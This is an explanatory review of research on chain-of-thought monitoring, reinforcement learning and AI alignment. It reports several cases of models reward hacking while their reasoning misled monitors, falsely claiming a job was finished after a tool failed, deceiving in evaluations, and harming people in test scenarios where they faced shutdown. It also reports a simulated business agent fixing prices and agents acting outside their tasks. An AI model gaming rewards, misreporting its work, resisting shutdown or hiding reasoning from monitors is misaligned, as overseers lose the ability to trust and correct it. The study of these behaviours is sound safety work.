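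On the first task, the chains of thought mostly discussed staying within the word limit, while the answers were up to three times as long as the limit. The reward did not encourage this mismatch. Training changed what the model produced, and a model can write a long answer without planning to. Replacing the monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, with the much more capable GPT-5.6 Luna raised the score by only 0.09 and caught no more hacks on the judging task. Yan and Hewitt also removed the word limit from the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted an instruction, and the average score stayed about the same (0.19 against 0.21).

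Their design is harsher than ordinary training because the reward favoured the wrong behaviour on every attempt, whereas most tests in a real training run are presumably sound. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary training by using rewards that accepted correct work but had a loophole. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on programming, mathematics, and translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. On the last two, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even though nobody had penalised the reasoning. The models' reasoning read like a genuine solution, but the answer used the loophole. Adding a penalty from the monitor made the problem worse in all three settings.

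### Drift into odd vocabulary

The words that models use in their reasoning can also change during training. According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article about a podcast interview, Bronson Schoen of the safety organisation Apollo Research has read unusually many chains of thought from OpenAI's models. Schoen reported that words such as "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" become much more frequent during training than they are in normal English. Schoen estimated that these words have roughly their English meaning a third of the time and are otherwise too vague to interpret. "Craft", one of the clearer ones, seems to mean composing the text that the user will see.

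In transcripts from a study of deceptive behaviour that Schoen worked on, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. Such words were more common when models answered graduate-level science questions than when researchers tested them for deception, which makes it less likely that the models use them mainly to hide something. Schoen thinks models develop this shorthand, as people do in private notes, because nothing pushes their reasoning towards standard English.

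Guan and colleagues argue that strange words matter only if they obscure something the monitor needs, in which case g-mean² should fall. The test is sensible, but they used only OpenAI models as monitors, and they concede that a monitor may share the quirks of a model from the same company. Automated monitors could therefore still follow reasoning that people no longer can.

Schoen also said that early in training, models wrote a good deal about what whoever was scoring them would want. Later they wrote about it less, while their behaviour followed the scorer's preferences more closely. The article adds that in security tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Fable had a cheating rate that was not low and was the least likely of the tested models to mention cheating in its reasoning. These are second-hand reports of an interview, but they agree with what Yan and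 Hewitt measured. Safety tests also become harder to interpret when models mention the scorer less, since OpenAI has found that models' awareness of being evaluated already influences the results.

### Evidence that the reasoning holds up

Guan and colleagues provide the best evidence from training at full scale. They use three kinds of evaluation. In the first, they plant an influence, such as a hint in the question, and test whether the monitor can tell that it changed the answer. In the second, they give the model mathematics and physics problems that a person can solve only with certain known theorems, and test whether the monitor can spot the model using one. In the third, they set tasks in which they can establish misbehaviour independently. For example, if a programming task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated.

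Guan and colleagues ran their monitorability evaluations throughout the training of two OpenAI models, o3 and an early version of GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In both cases monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a notable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. It mostly rose and fell with the amount of reasoning the model wrote. The rewards in these runs were probably imperfect, since Baker and colleagues had found exploitable tests in an earlier OpenAI run, yet monitorability did not collapse. However, this evidence comes from only two runs, and Guan and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to compress its reasoning.

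They also found that developers can make a model of a given ability easier to monitor by using more computation, because a small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly reflects the opposite tradeoff.

Other researchers had noticed that monitorability often improves early in reinforcement learning without anyone aiming for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, asked how dependable this is. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on different kinds of problem for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. The table gives the average gain in g-mean² on a selection of tests. The early gain is the difference between the starting model's score and the best score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is any improvement on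 that best score.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The improvement depends on the training data, and most of it comes early. Xiong and colleagues also produced it later, by training a model on everything except instructions and then on instructions alone. The larger model's best average score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the second stage. Becoming more capable did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. Training on very hard problems gave an average score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, possibly because the model found too few correct answers to learn from.

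The researchers also examined attention inside the models. Higher scores were associated with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the written reasoning. This is a reason for caution about the scores, because most of the tests plant something in the prompt, and a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention the planted item without relying much on its own reasoning. A second test altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer also changed. Its results agreed well with g-mean² for the larger model but less consistently for the smaller one.

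In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, a study of controllability, which is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. A model that can't do this on request will probably struggle to disguise its reasoning on its own initiative. The study used more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write in lower case or avoid certain words. The thirteen reasoning models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and continued to do so.

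Larger models had slightly more control over their written reasoning, and models that reasoned for longer had less. Reinforcement learning also reduced control, by more than a factor of ten in one open model with 7 billion parameters. Models had slightly more control when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI is cautious about what these results show, because following a harmless instruction is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, and nobody yet knows why control is so low. It promised to publish the controllability figure for each new frontier model, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which later turned out to be one of the models whose reasoning OpenAI had accidentally graded.

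Low controllability is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but less so about Yan and Hewitt's models, whose reasoning misled the monitor without any sign that they intended to.

### When two rewards conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training starts, whether it will damage a model's chain of thought. They divide the reward into a part that depends only on the output and a part that depends only on the reasoning text. The output reward shapes the computation the model needs to get the answer, and the reasoning reward shapes the words it writes. The effect on the chain of thought depends on how compatible the two rewards are.

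- They are in conflict if text that earns the reasoning reward cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward. A reward for passing tests by any means, combined with a penalty for writing about cheating, is an example.
- They are orthogonal if some text can do both. A model told to reason in capital letters can still write in capitals that it is going to cheat.
- They are aligned if text that earns the reasoning reward also helps to produce good answers, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a calculation.

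The framework assumes that the reasoning starts out transparent and predicts that only conflicting rewards will make it less so. The researchers tested this on two tasks, tracking a series of coin flips and writing code with a planted weakness. Monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. A length penalty, for example, was a conflicting reward on the coin task because it made the model abbreviate until a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier attempts to produce hidden reasoning failed.

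This framework explains several of the results. Baker and colleagues' second model faced a direct conflict, and its monitor failed. In Guan and colleagues' narrow run, the conflict was rare because the penalised topics seldom came up. The accidental grading at OpenAI may have done little visible harm for the same reason, since a grader that sees the reasoning creates a conflict only when it marks down something the model needs to write. Where nobody rewards the reasoning, as OpenAI intended for its frontier runs, the framework predicts no damage.

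Yan and Hewitt's experiment did not reward the reasoning either, and there the damage was severe. The DeepMind researchers exclude such cases because their framework mainly covers tasks that the model needs its chain of thought to complete. A model can exceed a word limit or prefer Gemini's answers without working anything out, so the reward could change its answers without changing its written reasoning. The programming shortcuts in OpenAI's training run took some planning, and the plans appeared in the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues saw the same contrast. Their monitors did well on most kinds of misbehaviour but missed many cases in which a tool had failed and the model lied about having finished the job, which takes no reasoning.

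Most of the results can therefore be predicted from whether the behaviour needs written reasoning and whether any part of the reward penalises the model for writing it. Misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning is often simple enough to detect in other ways, such as counting the words in an answer. A slight preference for one company's products is harder to detect because it shows only across many answers, and reading individual chains of thought would not reveal it.

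### Repairing the chain of thought

The easiest remedy needs no training. Guan and colleagues asked models follow-up questions about what they had just done and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the replies. Monitorability improved, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, so the reasoning contained more useful information than the replies did.

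Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, uses the fact that models tend to discuss whatever is in their prompt. It has four steps.

1. During an ordinary training run, the developer regularly saves the model's answers to 50 set questions, along with their rewards.
2. Another language model looks at the five questions whose rewards varied most and writes eight guesses at what the reward favours.
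3. The developer puts each guess into the prompt of the untrained model and keeps the one that raises its reward most.
4. The developer repeats the training from the start with this description in the prompt for half the attempts, but updates the model as though the description had not been there. The model learns to bring it up unprompted.

The method doesn't require anyone to know what is wrong with the reward. For the judging task, it generated a description saying that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality". The monitor flagged 85% of hacks, up from 18%, and average g-mean² rose from 0.13 to 0.37. A second version of the score, which measures whether the monitor can tell which reward the model was trained on, rose from an average of 0.17 to 0.59.

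The average hack rate fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, so the models mostly kept misbehaving but became more open about it. Monitors also raised more false alarms about properly trained models, especially on the judging task, and the developer has to do a second training run. The description may be the most useful product, since a developer who reads that the reward favours Gemini can correct the reward.

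Anwar and colleagues rely on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the prompt, Z the chain of thought and O the output, they want a high I(O; Z | X), which is how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output beyond what the prompt already does. They prove a limit on what any monitor can gain. Let Y be the property it looks for, such as cheating, and δ the improvement in the best possible monitor's accuracy when it reads the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

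δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating only if the reasoning contains information about cheating in a form the monitor can interpret.

To turn this into a reward, the training software takes several chains of thought for the same prompt and checks how probable each output is after its own chain of thought and after the others. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average of the four is 0.3, so the software computes ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98 and divides it by the length of the output to get the reward. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reasoning made no difference and the reward is ln 1 = 0. This method doesn't require anyone to label behaviour as good or bad.

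When Anwar and colleagues added this reward to training that included a monitor's penalty, the monitor stayed accurate. The models stopped cheating on the programming task, never started cheating in mathematics, and cheated less on the Lean task. A judge model also rated how fully the reasoning explained the answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. For programming, the rating was 0.8 after training on the task reward alone and 2.6 with both the monitor's penalty and the new reward. The legibility rating was close to 4 in both cases, so readable reasoning can still leave out most of the explanation. When the researchers told one model how the new reward worked and how it could be exploited, the judge found explicit attempts to exploit it in about 1% of cases.

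*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) later used the same idea as a separate training stage for models whose reasoning had already deteriorated. The training focused on the least informative chains of thought and limited how much the output after a given piece of reasoning could change. Without that limit, the model might raise its score by giving its words private meanings.

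They tested the repair on three kinds of damage. The first came from rewards for brevity. On a set of hard science questions, the repair recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the saving in length, but on competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. The second came from training against a monitor, after which the monitor flagged 1.4% of the model's hacks. The repair raised this to 37%, with false alarms on 4% of honest attempts, and reduced the model's cheating from 86% of cases to 27%. The third arose without reinforcement learning. A model began to obscure its reasoning after reading invented documents that taught it to conceal product faults and described a monitor watching for this. After the repair, the monitor caught 93% of the model's false denials, up from 40%.

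In the last two cases the repair changed the models' behaviour as well as their explanations, so the monitor had fewer and perhaps different cases to catch. Anwar and colleagues had damaged these models deliberately, and it is an open question whether the method works on problems that arise naturally in stronger models. When they tried it on undamaged models, monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether responses to three sets of harmful requests would be safe. But in other tests of undamaged models the chains of thought grew longer, about twice as long in one case. Developers pay for every token, so a repair that lengthens the reasoning works against the length penalties they use to cut costs.

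## Whether reinforcement learning wears away human imitation, 2024 to 2026

A clear chain of thought does not necessarily show where the model's aims came from. A model could describe a plan in plain English that no person would want. It could also drift into the odd vocabulary that Schoen described while trying to do something ordinary, such as please its user. The claimed benefits of human imitation include motives and concepts that people recognise from other people, as well as readable words. Outcome-based reinforcement learning can wear these away too, because it rewards whatever works.

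### The price of leaving the pretrained model

Developers can tie a model to its pretrained version by charging it for moving away. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives response x, π(x) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(x) the reward. Training then maximises

Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln [π(x)/π₀(x)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number β sets the price of separating. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy, meaning the full set of response probabilities, that scores highest:

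π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel, leaving

β ln Z − β Σ π(x) ln [π(x)/π*(x)].

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero when π = π*, so the objective is highest there. In statistical terms, the pretrained model is the prior and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

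Suppose a strange behaviour has a starting probability of 0.001 and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With β = 0.5, the reward multiplies the behaviour's weight by exp(2), or about 7.4, and its final probability is 0.0074/(0.0074 + 0.999), about 0.7%. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), about 22,000, and the final probability is about 96%. The results differ because a model that always behaved strangely would incur a penalty of β ln 1000 for departing from its starting probabilities. That penalty is about 3.5 when β = 0.5, which is more than the reward of 1, but only about 0.7 when β = 0.1.

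The pretrained probabilities therefore protect against strange behaviour only while the reward for it is small compared with β. If an ordinary behaviour earns the same reward, the ratio between their probabilities does not change. A response that the pretrained model would never give has π₀(x) = 0, and no reward can raise that probability.

### How developers loosened the penalty

Several published recipes for reasoning models have no such penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, left it out because a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway. *Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, gave the same reason and added that storing a second copy of the model for comparison wasn't worth the computing resources. *Olmo 3* (December 2025), a fully open model, described dropping the penalty as common practice and reported that this had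 not destabilised training. The largest American companies publish much less about their recipes.

*Learn from the Gap* (2026) links the change to clipping, which limits how much a single update can alter the model but not how much many updates can alter it in total. For example, if the limit let a behaviour's probability grow by a fifth with each update, 34 updates could raise it from 0.1% to about 50%.

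Where developers keep the penalty, it is often weak. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a system for training agents, sets the penalty's coefficient, β, at 0.01. Taken at face value, that multiplies the weight of a behaviour that earns one extra point of reward by exp(100), a 44-digit number. Training software differs in how it scales rewards, and real runs stop well before the optimum, so the figure shows only that the penalty would hardly restrain a behaviour with a clearly higher reward.

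*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a more recent version. This helps keep long training stable, but the penalty then discourages drift from the newer version instead of the original. The table continues the example with β = 0.5, assuming for simplicity that training reaches its optimum before each replacement.

| Rounds of training completed | Probability of the strange behaviour |
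|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 28.8% |
| 4 | 74.9% |

The penalty also works in only one direction. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it discourages a model from producing what the reference model rarely produced, but not from abandoning things the reference model did well. A model can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" behaviours with little penalty, provided the reference model already had them. Cheating on a test is one such behaviour, since people have written about it at length.

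Even without a penalty, the pretrained model influences the outcome because training starts from it. In a simplified mathematical model, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that unpenalised training settles on whichever successful strategies were most probable at the start. Sampling also favours behaviours that were already likely, because training can reinforce only what the model tries. One OpenClaw-RL setting makes 256 attempts per training step, eight at each of 32 tasks. At that rate, a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about every four steps and could be reinforced, while one with a probability of one in a billion would appear about once in four million steps.

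### Abilities the base model already had

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what pretraining supplied, a trained model should do little that its base model (the version before this training) could not. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, a base model with a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt would have a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99%. If training raised that chance to 90% on half the problems and lowered it to zero on the rest, pass@1 would rise to 45% but pass@256 would fall to 50%.

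Yue and colleagues found this pattern, in a milder form, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them when the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers checked that lucky guesses did not explain the result, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K questions that a base model solved.

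On two competition problems, the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the base model's own most typical answers. This is the most direct evidence that training selected behaviour the base model already had, but it comes from only two problems. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 did not preserve the base model's range, and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty.

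*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a later study of a small mathematics model, reached a similar conclusion. It identified 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. About 86% of the strengthening of the model's internal features happened in the first 50 training steps, and most of this early change concerned formatting. Reasoning improved more slowly, and according to the study, long training can add modest new ability.

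Other papers found that reinforcement learning did more than select among answers the base model could already produce. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reported that, for a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept improving. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems became solvable while others dropped out of reach, so the total number of solvable problems can fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's.

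*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reconciles many of these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning added new ability only on tasks that pretraining had covered poorly, and only when the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Much of the pretraining text is mathematics and programming, so studies of reinforcement learning in those subjects tend to find little new ability.

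This evidence concerns abilities, so any conclusion about motives is an inference. A model that learns to solve problems in pretraining probably learns how to pursue goals there too. But pretraining text describes fraudsters and fictional killer robots as well as honest assistants, so selecting among behaviors learned from it guarantees that the result will be familiar, but not that it will be honest or safe. The new abilities also appear in areas where human writing offers the least guidance, and companies now want agents to work in many of those areas.

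### The assistant as a selected character

Anthropic's persona selection account holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to last. If later training teaches little that is fundamentally new, the assistant must be built mostly from what the model learned in pretraining. Reusing the ability to simulate people is also an easier way to fit the training than building a new kind of agent from scratch, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

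They admit that the evidence on the first reason is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that training draws on abilities the models already have. In another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

Part of a trained model still behaves like a text predictor. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued the text as though the line came from a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. A second test is harder to explain. The researchers wrote a user's message promising one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, either a sum about dice or a program for poisoning a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message instead of replying to it. The model wrote that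 the coin had landed on the side for the dice sum 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. The pretrained version showed no such preference, so training had given the model preferences that affected text outside the assistant's own speech.

Marks and colleagues therefore consider a range of possibilities. At one end, the network only simulates characters, and every goal belongs to one of them. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant to serve them. In between, it might learn a simple rule for switching characters. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to change its manner until the user responds. It would then pursue engagement through replies that each seem human, even if none of the characters it played cared about engagement.

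They expect much larger amounts of later training to weaken the first reason. They're less sure about the second, but think it might fail for models that handle industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories at once, because no character in human writing does that. In their experience, the account remained as good a guide to behaviour during 2025, even though such training grew substantially that year. They work closely with the models, but they gave no measurement to support this impression.

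Leike's *Alignment is not solved* has better evidence on behaviour over the same period. The first models to receive heavy reinforcement learning were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, o1 was frequently deceptive in evaluations, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. Leike wrote a worried internal memo at Anthropic in 2025 and later said it had not aged well. Anthropic's main measure was automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too.

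Just by adding some example data and some reinforcement learning tasks, Anthropic almost entirely stopped models from harming people in scenarios where, for example, the models faced being shut down. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also found that more capable models were better aligned on several measures, but called the improvement too small given the higher stakes.

These results show that developers can increase reinforcement learning and still correct the behaviour they can detect. They don't show whether the corrected behaviour comes from a human-like character, since a model could pass an audit for other reasons. Leike thinks awareness of being tested explains only a minor part of Anthropic's progress. He also writes that the increase in reinforcement learning is unfinished, and that alignment so far has been "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand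 what models produce.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments. Learning to reward hack led to serious misalignment in other situations, although nobody had trained the models for it, as Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, describes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). This is the clearest sign that ordinary outcome-based training can damage a model's motives as well as its written reasoning.

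In a related experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues argue that training makes a model more likely to take on the sort of character who would give the trained answers. Someone who secretly plants weaknesses in a customer's program is unlikely to be an honest assistant, so each example makes a malicious character more probable. Learning to cheat on tests should have a similar effect.

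The effect of changing the request supports this explanation. When the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious. If the reward had simply built a new drive to cause damage, the wording of the request should have mattered much less. Marks and colleagues compare training with the explicit request to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. Hubinger lists this method, called inoculation prompting, among the ways to reduce the harm from reward hacking.

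Interpretability research supports this. In a version of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. In these cases, one human-like persona seems to have replaced another. The human-imitation prior survived, which is why researchers could recognise the problem and find a remedy.

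### Training on long tasks

Hubinger thinks these are the easy cases. At the start of 2024 he estimated a 5–10% chance of catastrophe from pretraining producing a misaligned model by itself, 10–15% from reinforcement learning accidentally selecting a bad persona, and 20–25% from reinforcement learning on long tasks. By late 2025 he had lowered the first estimate to 1–5% because larger pretrained models had remained predictors, but he still considered the third problem the most worrying.

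1. Companies can make a lot of money from AI that pursues goals over long periods, such as an AI chief executive. Such work rewards gaining resources and influence.
2. Doing it well requires consistent pursuit of long-term goals. Enough training on it will probably create an agent that does this, whereas a small amount only draws out a persona the model already has.
3. Most agents with long-term goals would want to keep them, so they would pretend to be aligned during training.
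4. An agent that pretends well earns the same reward as one that is sincere. The reward therefore puts no pressure on its real goals, which can be anything.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Experiments on mathematics don't settle it, because they use short problems that human writing covers well. The KL formula makes it plausible, since a behaviour that brings a much larger reward can become common despite a tiny starting probability if the penalty is weak. But training has to come across the behaviour first. Human writing is also full of people who pursue long-term goals, so a model trained to run a company might simply become more like an ambitious executive. In one simulation, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as many human executives have done.

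Hubinger wrote that nobody had yet done much training of this kind, so the danger was untested. He gave Vending-Bench, an evaluation in which a model runs a vending business, as an example of a task that would select for power-seeking if developers trained on it.

Hubinger separately argues that as models become more capable, training may begin to favour the persona of a superintelligent AI. Training favours characters a model can play well, and a weak model plays a superintelligence badly, but a more capable model plays it better. The character's traits would come from the model's guesses about how such a machine would behave, and one version of it would be good at hiding bad intentions. In this case the human-imitation prior would survive but become less useful, because human writing contains no real superintelligence to imitate.

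By September 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that optimisation was already weakening what pretraining had supplied. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes two ways to align a model. The first rewards the model for following written principles, which works well on average but may fail in situations that training did not cover. The second, of which persona selection is an example, relies on pretraining and steers the model towards the better-behaved part of what it learned there. Pachocki argues that under enough pressure to reach very hard objectives, a model aligned in the second way may learn "to reason in a motivated way", bending well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal.

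Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, though he is judging a competitor's method. He also reports a failure at his own company, OpenAI, whose agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside their task. The episode suggests that a good character chosen from human writing can give way when the rewards for doing so are large enough. It doesn't show that the model's motives had become alien, because motivated reasoning is a common human weakness.

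### Whether safe AI needs human-like motives

The loss of human-like motives matters most if safety depends on them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien goals, and that a powerful system pursuing them would be catastrophic. Joseph Carlsmith replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025).

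Carlsmith accepts that alien motives are a serious problem in an AI that cares about the long-term state of the world and optimises extremely hard for it. So are human-like motives with even a minor flaw, because extreme optimisation magnifies small errors. But he says developers do not need to build AI of that kind. A system that does the task it is given, and doesn't try to steer the future, can have some odd preferences without threatening anyone. He considers this especially relevant to AI of intermediate ability, which could help people make its successors safe.

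Suppose a programming agent develops an odd preference for a particular file layout. If it stops when it finishes the assignment, its owner has some tidying to do, but if it plans years ahead and can acquire resources, it may try to make the world's software use that layout. Drexler had made a similar distinction between how much a system knows and how much it tries to do. Kumar and Garrabrant's objection to human models also fits, since they wanted useful systems with as little knowledge of people as possible.

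Carlsmith and Hubinger therefore disagree more about what companies will train than about motives. If the market rewards AI that runs businesses over years, developers may build the long-term optimisers that Carlsmith concedes are dangerous. Human-likeness would then matter a great deal, while training would put more pressure on it.

### Learning from experience in place of human data

Some researchers see human imitation as a limit to overcome. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) called the period of large language models the "Era of Human Data" and predicted that a new generation of agents would become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to Physics World, Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system existing human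 knowledge does not answer AI's deepest question, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself.

Sutton made the case more fully in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, reported by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He argued that language models learn to behave as people do, but cannot check whether their output is true because they have no goal of their own and no reward signal from the world. He added that developers have used up much of the best human text, whereas an agent that acts and observes the results produces new data as it improves. He cited AlphaGo and AlphaProof, a mathematical reasoning system, to show that this works. In both cases a program can score every result exactly, by the rules of Go or of formal proof, which is not possible for most human activities.

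Investors have backed the idea. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence in London, and 中财网's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, a European record for a first funding round. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer and describes its plan to build "superlearners" on Google's computers. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that in September the company recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, aiming to reach superintelligence by the methods behind game-playing AI. Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes its aim of building agents that learn continually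 from their own experience "rather than from us".

Funding on this scale shows that investors take the approach seriously, but it isn't evidence that the approach will work outside games and mathematics. If it does, most of the reasons for expecting familiar human motives will no longer apply. Marks and colleagues note that some programs learned chess and Go from random starting weights, without any human games, so their pursuit of a goal cannot come from a human character. In the KL formula, π₀ would no longer be a model of human writing, so even a strict penalty would not keep the system close to anything human.

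The designers' choice of reward would also matter more for a system of this kind. Without human data, it would have only the reward to guide it, like the robot that flipped its Lego brick to earn its reward, unless its designers found another way to tell it what they wanted.

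## Frontier models do more without writing their reasoning down, September to December 2026

Agents that learn without human text are still mostly plans, but a smaller change has already reached a product. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, can solve much harder problems than OpenAI's earlier models without writing a chain of thought. Monitors have less to read when a model writes less of its reasoning down. OpenAI, its critics and the British government's AI Security Institute, which tested the model before its release, agree that this is happening but disagree about the cause. OpenAI could reverse a design choice, but if models write less simply because they are getting better, every company will face the same problem.

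### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer picks each word (or other token) using a fixed number of layers. A layer can do many calculations at once, but it can use only results from the layers below it, so calculations that depend on one another have to happen in successive layers. Rereading earlier text doesn't remove this limit, because a layer can use only what lower layers worked out about that text.

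Suppose a prompt lists many numbered boxes, each holding the number of another box, and asks which box you reach if you start at box 1 and follow the numbers for 1,000 moves. Each move depends on the result of the previous one. If each layer can make one move, a model with 100 layers can make 100 moves before it has to write a word. It can write the number of the box it has reached, which becomes part of its input, and continue from there. The whole trail takes at least 1,000/100 = 10 written words, the tenth being the answer.

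If the model ran its 100 layers twice for every word, it would make 200 moves per word and need only five words. A model that runs L layers k times for each word must write at least S/(kL) words, rounded up, to solve a problem with S dependent steps.

Real chains of thought are much longer than this minimum, partly because each token carries so little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, whereas the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

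Korbak and colleagues based much of their case for monitoring on this limit, and they expected the gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, to require long planning. But the limit applies to the number of steps, and a better model may need fewer of them, just as a person who knows the times tables by heart skips the additions that a beginner writes out. If training taught the model to make two moves per layer, it would finish the trail in five words without running any layer twice. An observer who saw only the shorter chain of thought couldn't tell whether the model was making more moves per layer or running layers more than once.

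### Running the same layers more than once

Recurrent depth means passing the same text through a model's layers more than once before it writes the next word. Engineers also call such a model a looped transformer. The saving Hashim describes comes from having a smaller model. A model that runs 50 layers twice can take as many dependent steps per word as one that runs 100 layers once, with half as many layers to store. The second pass still takes computation, but a model that does more computation per word may need to write fewer words, and developers pay for each word.

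Critics worry that as k grows, the model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If it ran its 100 layers ten times per word, it could follow the whole trail of boxes and write only the answer. Researchers call reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers "neuralese".

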